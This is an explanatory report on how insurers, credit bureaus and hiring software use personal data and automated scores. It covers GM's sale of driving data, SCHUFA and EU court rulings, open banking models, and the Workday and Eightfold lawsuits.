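Safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring, as the theory predicts. Those who accepted became about 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them. If the three drivers who share data in the $150 example improved that much for a year, their expected costs would fall by $540, more than the $450 of privacy they gave up. The improvement depends on drivers knowing that their behavior affects the price. GM's customers had no such reason to drive more carefully, because they didn't know insurers could see the data.

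Unraveling didn't go far, as most customers declined monitoring even though many could have expected a discount. The insurer had to offer large discounts to persuade those who accepted, and it couldn't raise prices much for drivers who refused, because they could leave for a competitor. Jin and Vasserman estimated that the program still substantially increased both the insurer's profits and the total benefit to drivers and insurers.

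They also simulated a rule requiring the insurer to share its monitoring data with competitors. Each insurer would then have less reason to pay drivers for data that its rivals could also use, so fewer drivers would be monitored and consumers would be worse off. The brokers that bought GM's data made it available to competing insurers, but they didn't have to persuade drivers to be monitored because GM had already collected the data.

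This is good evidence that refusing monitoring can remain affordable, but it comes from one insurer at a time when drivers could easily get unmonitored quotes. The study also found that inconvenience kept people from signing up for monitoring. A connected car already has the sensors, so signing up may take only one tap, and a carmaker can show the request every time the car starts.

### When sharing data lowers prices

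Drivers might do better if they could decide which insurers see their data. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman modeled this choice in *Consumer Control and Privacy Policies*, both for a market with a single seller and for one with competing sellers. In their model the data shows how much a customer would pay, whereas in the five-driver example it shows how much a driver costs to insure.

GM can serve as an example of a single seller, since only GM can sell OnStar for a GM car. Suppose the amounts drivers would pay for a subscription are evenly spread from $0 to $100, and an extra subscriber costs GM nothing. If GM knows nothing about individual drivers, it earns the most by charging $50. Now suppose each driver can either reveal exactly what the subscription is worth to her or say nothing.

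A driver who reveals how much the subscription is worth to her gains nothing, because GM charges her that full amount. So everyone who values it above the price for silent customers stays silent, and GM has no reason to set that price below $50. If GM expects everyone to reveal their value, it may even treat silence as a sign that a driver would pay $100. No driver does better in any version of this market than she would if GM had to charge everybody the same price. Ali and colleagues conclude that when there is one seller, a ban on personalized prices is better for consumers than an option to refuse tracking.

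More detailed control over what drivers disclose can help them. If a driver could prove only that the subscription is worth less than $50 to her, GM's best price for that group would be $25. People who value it at between $25 and $50 would then buy it for $25, and those who value it at more than $50 would still pay $50.

When insurers compete, even a simple choice to share data or not can help drivers, as long as they make it separately for each company. Suppose two insurers have equal costs, and half the drivers prefer each one, by amounts spread evenly from $0 to $200. Without any data, both insurers charge $200 above cost. If a driver can choose separately, she shows her data to the insurer she likes less, which offers her a policy at cost because that is the only way to win her. The insurer she prefers can then charge only as much above cost as her preference is worth to her.

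A driver who would pay $30 more for her favorite insurer shares her data with it too and pays $30 above cost. A driver who would pay $150 more withholds her data from it, as does everyone else with a strong preference, and the insurer's most profitable price for that group is $100 above cost. No driver pays more than half the original markup.

This is a better argument for data sharing than the promise of discounts for careful drivers, because everyone benefits. But the argument depends on drivers choosing who gets their data. Smart Driver took away that choice by sending the data to brokers, from whom any insurer could license it. The consent rules that now bind GM would meet the model's conditions only if customers could approve one insurer and refuse another.

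The model also shows how a small inconvenience could bring back unraveling with a single seller. Suppose hiding is an inconvenience equivalent to losing $2, perhaps because it means searching through menus. If the lowest-value customer in the silent group values the product at $60, the seller will charge the group at least $60. Customers who value it at between $60 and $62 are then better off revealing. Once they do, the lowest value in the group rises, and the process repeats until nobody is silent. This small inconvenience makes everyone disclose, whereas in the five-driver example people stayed silent because they valued privacy highly. Whether a car asks drivers to opt in or requires them to opt out could therefore matter as much as the law that gives them the choice.

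### Whether a carmaker will sell privacy

A driver could also avoid the problem by buying a car that doesn't report on her. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reviewed the privacy policies of 25 car brands and gave all of them its warning label. Nineteen said they could sell personal data. Only Renault and Dacia, which belong to the same company and don't sell cars in the United States, said all drivers could have their data deleted. The review covered what companies reserved the right to do, so it doesn't show how many were selling data to insurers.

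GM's American customers have since gained stronger rights than most of those policies offered in 2023, including the rights to access and delete their data and to choose whether to allow collection before it starts. Regulators required GM to grant these rights, but their orders do not bind its competitors.

No major carmaker tried to win customers by promising not to sell their data, which is puzzling. Unraveling should work on companies as well as drivers. A carmaker with good practices has a reason to advertise them, and buyers should then become suspicious of carmakers that don't. In *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?*, Cooper (2023) asks why this rarely happens, noting that IKEA advertises the price of a bookcase but says little about what it does with the buyer's data.

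One explanation is that customers can't check a privacy promise, even after years of owning the product. A buyer who asked GM about insurers would have heard a reassuring but false answer. Even Kashmir Hill, the reporter who exposed the sales, discovered only later that GM had been sending data from her own household's Chevrolet to both brokers, according to an extract from her account on beSpacific, a legal research blog. A rival's honest promise would have sounded the same as GM's, so it would have won few customers.

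Cooper also considers whether buyers don't care enough about privacy. If so, forcing companies to explain their data practices would waste money, because the explanations wouldn't change what anyone buys. More privacy may also mean giving up other things people want, and Cooper cites his own earlier finding that products with better privacy grades tended to have lower user ratings. Companies may not know how their practices compare with their competitors'.

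The GM case fits the first explanation better. GM made so little from each driver's data that not selling it would have cost the company about the price of a coffee per car. If buyers had valued a trustworthy promise not to sell their data at more than that, a carmaker could have profited from making one. Customers objected once they knew, and GM closed the program. But anger at a broken promise doesn't show how many people would choose their next car for its privacy when they also have to consider price, size and reliability.

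Apple competed on privacy with the iPhone's tracking prompt. Users could see the prompt working, and the companies that lost money were mostly app developers and advertisers. A carmaker would have to give up its own income from selling driving data and persuade buyers that it had stopped.

Cooper wants companies that lie to face large penalties. In 2023 he argued that the FTC's powers were too weak for this because it usually couldn't fine a company for a first deception about data. That criticism still applies to the order against GM. The states' $220 million penalty is closer to what he wanted. It could help honest carmakers make believable promises, but GM had sold the data for about four years before the New York Times exposed it, and the penalty came more than two years later.

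## Automated credit scoring in Germany and the United States

Insurers bought GM's driving records to judge who was likely to crash. Lenders have bought records for much longer to judge who is likely not to repay, and landlords and phone companies use them too. A driver who won't share her braking data can usually still get ordinary insurance, but a person with no credit record may be unable to get a loan, lease or phone contract. Some lenders now use other data, but avoiding credit records is still a poor way to escape monitoring. People do have clearer rights to challenge a credit score than a plate search or a police risk score.

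### What a score predicts

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to pay what they owe. Credit bureaus, which collect payment records from lenders and other companies, compare the person with past borrowers with similar records and assume the person will behave as they did. FICO, the best-known American score, ranks people by the chance that they will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within about two years.

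SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, has data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organizations. IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* reports that more than 10,000 companies supply the data, including banks, insurers, and phone and utility providers. The records show which accounts and loans people have, and whether they missed payments or a bank canceled their credit.

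German credit checks of this kind leave out income and employment, according to Expatica, a guide for foreign residents. A rich person can therefore score badly. One man told a consumer advice center that he had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but that SCHUFA had given him 695 points out of 999.

SCHUFA introduced that scale in March 2026. The new score adds up points for twelve criteria, while the old method used about 250, and SCHUFA says individuals and companies now see the same number for the first time. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25% of the companies that bought the old industry scores have switched, and that about half are expected to do so by the end of 2026. The deadline is the end of 2028. Until then, many Germans can look up a score that the company judging them doesn't use.

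American lenders mostly use versions of FICO, but their options are growing. In July 2025 the US housing finance regulator announced that lenders could use a rival score, VantageScore 4.0, for mortgages they sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many American home loans. FICO has announced versions that count "buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers pay in installments.

### Having no record

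The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator for household finance, calls people without a credit record "credit invisible." CFPB (2025) estimates that their number fell from 13.5 million in December 2010 to 7.0 million, or 2.7% of adults, in December 2020. The 2010 figure corrects the bureau's widely cited 2015 estimate of 25.9 million, or 11% of adults.

The old estimate was too high mainly because the bureau's data had left out people whose only records were postponed student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of these people still had no score, since such records rarely contain enough information to calculate one, so the correction only lowered the share of adults without a score in 2010 from 19.3% to 18.4%. In 2020, another 9.8% of adults had a record but no score, because the record contained too little information or no recent activity. Altogether,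 about 32 million American adults, or one in eight, had no score that year.

Few of these people are likely to have chosen privacy. Bureaus don't usually share data across borders, so someone who moves to Germany starts with no score there, even if they repaid loans at home. Young people are in a similar position. A 22-year-old complained to a German advice center that the new SCHUFA score treated things that are normal at his age, such as short contracts, as risks.

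Anyone who wanted to stay out of credit files would find it hard to live normally. Vzbv notes that in Germany, opening a current account or signing a mobile phone contract regularly sets off a credit check. Americans can freeze their credit files for free, which stops new lenders from seeing them. But lenders usually turn down applicants whose files they can't see, so people have to unfreeze their files whenever they want to borrow.

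### Ten traces left at an online shop

Lenders can also score people who have no credit record by using data that customers leave behind without thinking. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) examined about 270,000 purchases at a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent goods before customers paid, so it was in effect lending to them. In just under 1% of cases, the customer didn't pay and the shop passed the debt to a collection agency.

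The researchers used ten details that the website recorded when a customer ordered:

- the type of device, its operating system, the time of day, and how the customer had reached the site
- whether the customer's browser settings refused tracking
- the email provider, and whether the address contained the customer's name, contained a number, or had a typing error
- whether the customer typed in lower case only

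Customers who typed their names in lower case were more than twice as likely to default, and Android users defaulted more often than iPhone users. The score used ten details about each customer, including whether they had refused tracking.

The researchers measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen customer who defaulted has a riskier score than a randomly chosen customer who paid. A coin toss would get 50%, and a perfect score would get 100%.

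The bureau score had an AUC of 68.3% and the ten details 69.6%, so a few facts about phones and email addresses predicted default slightly better than years of payment records. Combining the two raised the AUC to 73.6%, because each contains information the other lacks. The ten details worked about as well for customers without a bureau score as for everyone else.

To illustrate these percentages, suppose a shop has 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000 won't pay. It refuses to let the riskiest-looking customers pay later, with a cutoff that turns away a tenth of those who would have paid, or 9,900 people. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve among both payers and non-payers.

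| Data the shop uses | AUC | Non-payers it refuses, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau score | 68.3% | about 270 |
| Ten details | 69.6% | about 290 |
| Both | 73.6% | about 350 |

Even with both kinds of data, about 97% of the people the shop refuses would have paid. These errors arise because default is rare among its customers, and facial recognition and predictive policing have the same problem. The policy may still be worthwhile for the shop, because one unpaid sofa can wipe out the profit on many others. Refused customers can still buy the sofa if they pay up front.

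People could easily defeat some of these signals, for example by capitalizing their names. If many did, capitalization would stop predicting anything, and the shop would rely more on signals that cost money to fake, such as an expensive phone. In *Digital footprints and credit scoring*, a VoxEU summary of their work, the researchers warn that more of people's communication will become traceable as they connect more devices to the internet. They also raise the possibility of discrimination, since an email provider or phone brand can be a proxy for age or income.

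### When a score is a decision

In Germany, a woman known in court papers as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not say which facts it had used or how much each counted, saying that this was a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

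In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection authority of Hesse, the state where SCHUFA is based. The authority rejected the complaint in 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

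The Wiesbaden judges saw a gap in the law that could leave applicants without a detailed explanation. If only the bank counts as making the decision, SCHUFA doesn't owe the applicant one, and the bank can't give one because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) closed the gap by asking whether a score meets the three conditions in Article 22:

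- It counts as a decision, because the law uses the word broadly enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will pay.
- It rests solely on automated processing, because software produces it from personal data.
- It has a significant effect, because a poor score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, according to the Wiesbaden court.

The Court treated producing a score as an automated decision in itself only when the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 prohibits automated decisions of this kind unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

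The judgment was narrower than Max Schrems's campaign group noyb suggested. In noyb's *CJEU landmark rulings on “credit ranking” and review of DPAs*, the lawyer Marco Blocher said that assigning people an incomprehensible score and automatically refusing contracts was "a thing of the past." The Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden, where the judges had to decide whether German law already authorized scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons. By then SCHUFA said it had erased the disputed score, more than five years after OQ first complained.

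### The right to an explanation

An Austrian case dealt with how much a company must explain about an automated credit check. A phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so the refusal made no sense to her.

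On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the applicant was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, describes the standard. A formula would not be enough, since few people could use it. A company can instead tell the applicant how different data about her would have changed the result. If it claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

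Germany then passed a law that authorizes scoring and limits it. The law appeared in the federal law gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), in May, and its scoring rules take effect on November 20, 2026. Scores may not use a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data, or payments into and out of bank accounts. Anyone can ask what data went into a score, which criteria counted most, how reliable the score is, and who received it. People can also contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide. A lender that refuses a consumer loan because of a bureau's report must immediately tell the applicant about the refusal and what the report said.

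The list does not mention phone models, email providers or the time of day, although other data protection rules still apply to them. A shop like the one in the furniture study would have to show that such details help predict payment, and the study is evidence that they do. The ban on names might rule out checking whether an email address contains the customer's name.

In the United States, by contrast, a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving the application. The notice must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also name the bureau, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. American applicants can learn the main reasons without having to sue, but the lender need not explain why a particular fact counted against them.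 No general rule gives them a right to human review.

### Whether contesting a score changes the result

The best evidence on errors comes from a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study in which 1,001 American consumers checked their credit reports with expert help. About one in five had an error that a bureau corrected after they disputed it. Slightly more than one in ten saw their score change, and about one in 20 saw it change by more than 25 points. Disputes therefore fix real mistakes but leave most people's scores almost the same. The study is old, and few people have expert help.

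Many more Americans now complain about credit reporting. Of the 6.6 million complaints that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received in 2025, about 5.8 million concerned credit or consumer reporting, according to PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave*. These totals don't measure how many complaints were justified or helped someone get a loan. In August 2025, the bureau proposed supervising only reporting companies with annual receipts above $41 million, up from $7 million, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). This would end supervision of smaller specialist companies but not of the largest credit bureaus.

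Vzbv examined complaints that German advice centers received between March and May 2026, after SCHUFA changed its score. One man wrote to SCHUFA to request information and a correction and got no answer. Another asked it to correct how long he had lived at his address, and SCHUFA asked for an official certificate that he would have had to pay for. A third requested a review and was told that the score was correct and could not be changed. The advice centers pass on especially striking cases, so these complaints don't show how often such problems occur. They also all predate the new law.

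The complaints also show that contesting a score can't fix every problem. SCHUFA's points are simple enough for applicants to add up by hand, which gives them much of the explanation the Court required in the Austrian case. But they may learn that their oldest credit card is too new. Because that fact is accurate, they can't have it corrected and can only wait. The new right to a human decision could help if the person deciding is willing to look beyond the score.

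German lawmakers don't seem to expect many such reviews. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the committee report on the law, estimates that handling contested scores will cost the roughly one dozen companies affected a total of €170,000 more a year. At the hourly wage the report assumes for answering information requests, that would pay for at most about 2,900 hours of work. SCHUFA alone has files on 68 million people. A March 2026 survey described by Fiedler (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, found that most Germans had never looked up their score, which may partly explain the low estimate.

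### Lenders with other data

Economists answer these concerns by pointing to competition. If the usual score misjudges people, another lender can profit by judging them better. He, Huang and Zhou, three economists at American universities, cite research on "invisible primes," people with low scores or short credit histories who are nonetheless likely to repay. One of these studies used data from Upstart, an American online lender whose model draws on more than credit records, and found that a traditional model would have rejected more applicants and charged higher interest to those it approved. These borrowers escaped the usual score by letting another company collect more data about them.

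Several people in Germany also told the advice centers that they had lost points for changing their bank, phone or electricity provider to save money. SCHUFA says it is working on the problem. According to PwC Legal, the new score treats all credit inquiries within 28 days as one, so comparing loan offers should lower people's scores less than before.

Open banking, which is meant to make competition easier, lets customers instruct their bank to send their account data to another company. EU law requires banks to allow this, and about 80 countries had some kind of government-led open banking effort by October 2021. In the United States, a 2019 pilot called UltraFICO let borrowers add bank account data to their ordinary credit score. Account data shows income, rent and gambling, so an online lender that receives it can assess applicants it would otherwise have to refuse.

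### How sharing by choice can hurt every borrower

He, Huang and Zhou (2023), in *Open banking*, show that this can go wrong even when sharing is voluntary. In their model, a bank and a fintech (a technology company that lends online) each test a borrower separately and then decide whether to make an offer. Each faces the winner's curse, the risk that it won a customer because its rival's test found a problem and the rival made no offer. This risk is greater for the lender with the weaker test, so it charges more or makes no offer, which leaves the stronger lender with less competition.

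Suppose 10,000 people each want to borrow $1,000, and 9,000 would repay while 1,000 would pay back nothing. Nobody accepts an interest rate above 30%, and lenders pay nothing for the money they lend. Before open banking, the bank's test catches 50% of those who wouldn't repay and the fintech's catches 45%. Both tests pass everyone who would repay. With account data, the fintech catches 95%. One person in 100 values privacy too much ever to share that data. With these invented numbers, the model gives the following results.

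| | Before open banking | Shares data | Doesn't share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate for a good borrower | 8.8% | 9.5% | 30% |
| Chance that a bad borrower gets a loan | 74% | 44% | 44% |

Good borrowers who share their data pay more than before, although the fintech now has better evidence that they will repay. When the two tests are almost equally accurate, the lenders compete hard, and the bank's total profit on these loans is about $50,000. When the fintech's test is much more accurate, the bank becomes cautious and the fintech makes about $426,000.

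No good borrower can improve her position by refusing to share her data. Good borrowers share, except for the few who value privacy most, while 44 bad borrowers opt out to avoid the better test. Lenders therefore treat anyone who doesn't share as a poor risk, as in the unraveling of car insurance prices. Only the bank will lend to this group, and it sometimes refuses. When it does lend, it charges the maximum rate. The people who value privacy most lose the most, though they did nothing differently.

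The result depends on the size of the fintech's lead. If its test had started far behind the bank's and ended up only slightly ahead, sharing would have made the lenders more equal and lowered rates. He and colleagues find that the harm also disappears if several fintechs are about equally good, or if banks catch up by investing in better analysis. Some people might also see fewer loans to borrowers who can't repay as a gain. In the model a failed loan doesn't harm the borrower, but in real life it can lead to years of debt.

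### What has happened with open banking

Early evidence is more encouraging than the model's worst case. In 2022 the economist Rachel Nam studied loan applications to the largest German fintech in consumer credit, where applicants could choose to share their account data. Those who shared were more likely to get a loan and paid lower interest. Approval rates rose most for applicants with low credit scores. Riskier borrowers were more willing to share than safer ones, so on this platform declining to share was not a sign of higher risk. But part of the harm in the model would be higher rates for people elsewhere, which data from one lender can't show.

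Research led by the economist Tania Babina compared countries and found that more fintechs entered the market after governments adopted open banking. Using British data, the researchers found that open banking helped consumers get credit and small firms find new lenders. They then estimated its overall effect with a model, in which competition increased but people who were riskier or cared more about privacy paid higher prices. Babina's group and He's disagree about how often borrowers as a whole lose, but both expect people who keep their data private to be worse off.

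Germany's new law could protect those people because it bans credit scores from using payments into and out of a bank account. Bitkom (2026), a German technology industry association, objected that the ban endangers fraud prevention and works against consumers' interests. Some applicants with short credit histories could lose their best evidence that they can repay a loan. The law also requires lenders to check an applicant's income and spending before granting a loan, and bank statements are an obvious source for that information.

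The ban may also be easy to get around. The far-right AfD, which voted against the law in committee, argued that the consent exception in EU law still applies, so borrowers will agree to the use of their data to get better terms. If the courts accept that reading, a lender could offer a lower rate to everyone who consents, and those who refuse would be in the same position as the 30% borrowers in the table. California's ban on pricing car insurance by braking or speed avoids this, because drivers have nothing to consent to.

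## Automated hiring screens and the Workday lawsuit

An American job applicant usually learns only that somebody else got the job, whereas a German borrower can find out that a credit bureau scored her and ask how. Before a recruiter saw the application, software may have ranked the resume, marked a test or scored a recorded interview. Many employers buy that software from the same companies, so an applicant may face the same system again at the next employer.

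### What the software does at each stage

The first filter is often a simple rule. An employer may ask whether applicants have a nursing license, and the application form turns away everyone who answers no. This rule uses no machine learning, and the employer alone chose it.

More than 11,000 organizations use software from Workday, a California company, to manage staff and hiring. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills it finds in a job posting and an application, then rates the match for the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Another feature, Fetch, searches past applicants and suggests them to recruiters for new openings.

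Some employers then ask for a personality test or a recorded interview, in which applicants answer set questions on camera and software scores the answers. HireVue, the best-known seller of recorded interviews, used to score facial movements as well. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about this. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped face analysis, though it continued to score what applicants said. Its chief executive said face analysis had added some value, but not enough to justify the concern it caused. Some employers now let an AI voice agent conduct the whole interview.

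Estimates of how common AI hiring tools are vary widely. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), citing numerous surveys, reports that more than 80% of US employers and nearly all of the 500 largest companies use AI tools in hiring. The Society for Human Resource Management's *2025 Talent Trends* survey found much lower use. About 43% of organizations used AI for any personnel task, about half of those used it in recruiting, and 44% of that group used it to screen resumes. Multiplying those shares gives roughly one employer in ten screening resumes with AI. Much of the AI that employers use in hiring writes job advertisements and does not evaluate applicants. But large companies, which receive the most applications, use screening software far more than small ones do.

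### Derek Mobley's rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and he has anxiety and depression. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes his allegations. He alleges that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and been rejected every time. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract job he was already doing there.

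Mobley sued Workday in 2023 rather than the companies that had rejected him. He argues that its software disadvantages Black, older and disabled applicants. His main claims rest on disparate impact, the legal principle that a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group, even if nobody intended that effect.

American discrimination law applies to employers, and Workday argued that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin rejected that defense in July 2024. The statutes count an employer's agents as employers, and she held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they would normally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had backed Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

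Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the discrimination to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt too, no one would be liable.

The ruling has a limit that matters for most automated screening. Lin compared a vendor whose software merely carries out the employer's rules to the maker of a spreadsheet, who isn't responsible for how a customer sorts the rows. Mobley's midnight rejection suggests that no human read his application, but a rule that Unum had set could have rejected him just as fast.

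### 1.1 billion rejections

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite others to join his age claim. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers applicants nationwide aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020. They qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

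Workday had objected that the group would be unmanageably large. It told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period, and that hundreds of millions of people might be able to sue. Lin answered that the estimate ignored the limits in the group's definition, and that people should not be denied notice just because a company is accused of discriminating against so many of them.

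The figure counts applications rather than people, and it includes applications from people under 40 and to employers that had never switched the AI on. It shows how much hiring passes through one company's software, but not how many of the rejections the software caused.

Lin also held that applicants do not have to show they would have gotten the job. Their alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Workday told KEYT, a California television station, that the order was a "preliminary, procedural ruling" based on allegations rather than evidence.

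### The case in late 2026

In June 2026 Lin ruled that applicants outside California can sue under that state's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software penalizes signs of illness, such as gaps in a work history, to proceed, but dismissed one about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked her in September to certify nationwide classes.

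More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up the group, which would leave each person to sue alone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments. The lawsuit now concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. Each employer decides whether to turn them on. Workday says there is no evidence that the features ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Among the employers that had rejected or ignored the plaintiffs, 112 had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 had not, and applicants reported the same results from both groups.

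The last point is weaker than it sounds, because people join a lawsuit like this after employers keep rejecting them. Rejection or silence is also the usual answer to any application, so the two sets of employers would look alike in such accounts even if the software were biased. A real test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the feature. The plaintiffs haven't produced that comparison. Their expert did not analyze age, because the records Workday handed over contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Still, fewer than one in five of the employers counted had turned on a feature the plaintiffs challenge, which undercuts the idea that one company's AI is judging everyone.

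Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027. Few applicants would pay for a lawyer to challenge one rejection, so splitting the group would end most of the claims in practice.

### Eightfold and the credit reporting law

In January 2026 two other job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, which scores applicants for companies including Microsoft and PayPal. They rely on a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets Americans see and correct their credit reports. The act also covers reports on a person's character or reputation that help an employer decide whom to hire.

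Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* uses Eightfold's own publications to describe how its software works. A language model first compares the resume with the job description. The software then calculates other measures, such as how many skills overlap, what job titles the applicant is likely to hold in the future, how closely she resembles people who have done the job well, and how likely she is to join that kind of company. It combines these into a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, using tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes.

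Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. She applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal on December 17, 2025, and got no interview. The only visible sign of Eightfold was its name in the web address of the application form. She says she could not opt out of the scoring without weakening her application.

If the law applies, an employer would have to tell applicants in a separate document that it is obtaining a report, get their permission, and show them the report before rejecting them based on it. Eightfold would have to investigate errors. Companies that break the law deliberately can owe each person between $100 and $1,000 per violation.

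Eightfold denies that the law applies. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software that employers use internally to analyze information applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that the company also says it does not "scrape social media and the like." Where the data comes from may matter a great deal, because a company that only reads applicants' resumes looks less like a credit bureau than one that adds facts from elsewhere. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance that supported the applicants' reading, but withdrew it in 2025.

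Holland & Hart, a law firm, points out that Mobley is about discriminatory results, while this case is about process. The difference affects what applicants could win. An applicant who sees her Match Score can correct a missing qualification, but she can't dispute a prediction about her future job titles. Similarly, German applicants can't dispute a SCHUFA score based on accurate facts.

### Monoculture

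When an employer misjudges an applicant, the applicant's most common recourse is to apply to another. This depends on the next employer making different mistakes, which is less likely when employers share a system, a situation known as monoculture.

If a qualified applicant applies to ten employers that each wrongly reject such people 20% of the time, the chance that all ten reject her depends on how many different screening systems they use.

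| Systems the ten employers use | Chance that all ten wrongly reject her |
|---|---|
| Ten, with independent errors | about 1 in 10 million |
| One shared by eight employers, and two others | 0.8% |
| Two, each shared by five employers | 4% |
| One shared by all ten | 20% |

If the employers use ten different systems, the chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant is 0.2¹⁰. With two systems, it is 0.2². The accuracy is the same in every row, and on average two of the ten employers reject her. Sharing a system concentrates the mistakes on fewer people, so with one system, four in five qualified applicants pass every screen and the fifth is rejected by all ten employers. An audit of any single employer would find the same 20% error rate in each case and miss this difference.

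Vendors reply that employers set their own criteria. Eightfold says its score measures the fit between a person and a particular job, so a low score for one job doesn't imply a low score for the next. Workday's customers can ignore its ratings. Even a little discretion helps a lot. If all ten employers share a system, but each interviews a low-scoring applicant anyway 10% of the time, the chance that a qualified person gets no interviews falls from 20% to about 7%. At 30%, it falls below 1%.

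That calculation assumes that recruiters look at low-scoring applications, and Kistler and Bhaumik allege that they typically don't. Separate criteria also can't correct the software's mistakes in reading a resume. If it doesn't recognize a foreign degree, it will make that mistake for every employer that asks for a degree.

### Why employers would still choose the same system

Monoculture can hurt employers as well as applicants. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using a model in which companies choose between a shared algorithm and their own reviewers.

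Two companies each hire one of the same three finalists, one of whom is outstanding. Human reviewers rank her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, and the two companies' reviewers make mistakes independently. The software ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The companies pick in random order.

| What the companies use | Chance that one of them hires her | Chance for each company |
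|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 88% | 44% |
| One uses software, one uses reviewers | 91% | 50.5% with software, 40.5% with reviewers |
| Both use the same software | 85% | 42.5% |

Each company does better with the software, whatever its rival does. Software raises a company's chance from 44% to 50.5% if the rival uses reviewers, and from 40.5% to 42.5% if the rival uses software. So both buy it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The software makes fewer mistakes, but when it overlooks her for the first company, the second has no new information to correct the error.

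In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg extended the analysis to markets with many employers and applicants and found more mixed results. Employers who share an algorithm still tend to hire weaker people, as long as the errors follow a fairly ordinary pattern. But the number of jobs doesn't change, so an applicant whom the system wrongly shuts out makes room for someone else. More of the people who get jobs also get their first choice, because the employers all want the same people. Sending out many applications helps less than it does when employers judge separately, since someone with time to apply to 200 separate employers gets 200 chances that one will overrate her.

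### Do different systems make the same mistakes?

Employers that buy from different vendors can still end up with similar errors. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared commercial services that classify images, speech and text, none of which were hiring tools. Every service misclassified some of the same inputs, and this happened more often than it would have if their errors were independent. Improvements to individual services rarely reduced these shared failures.

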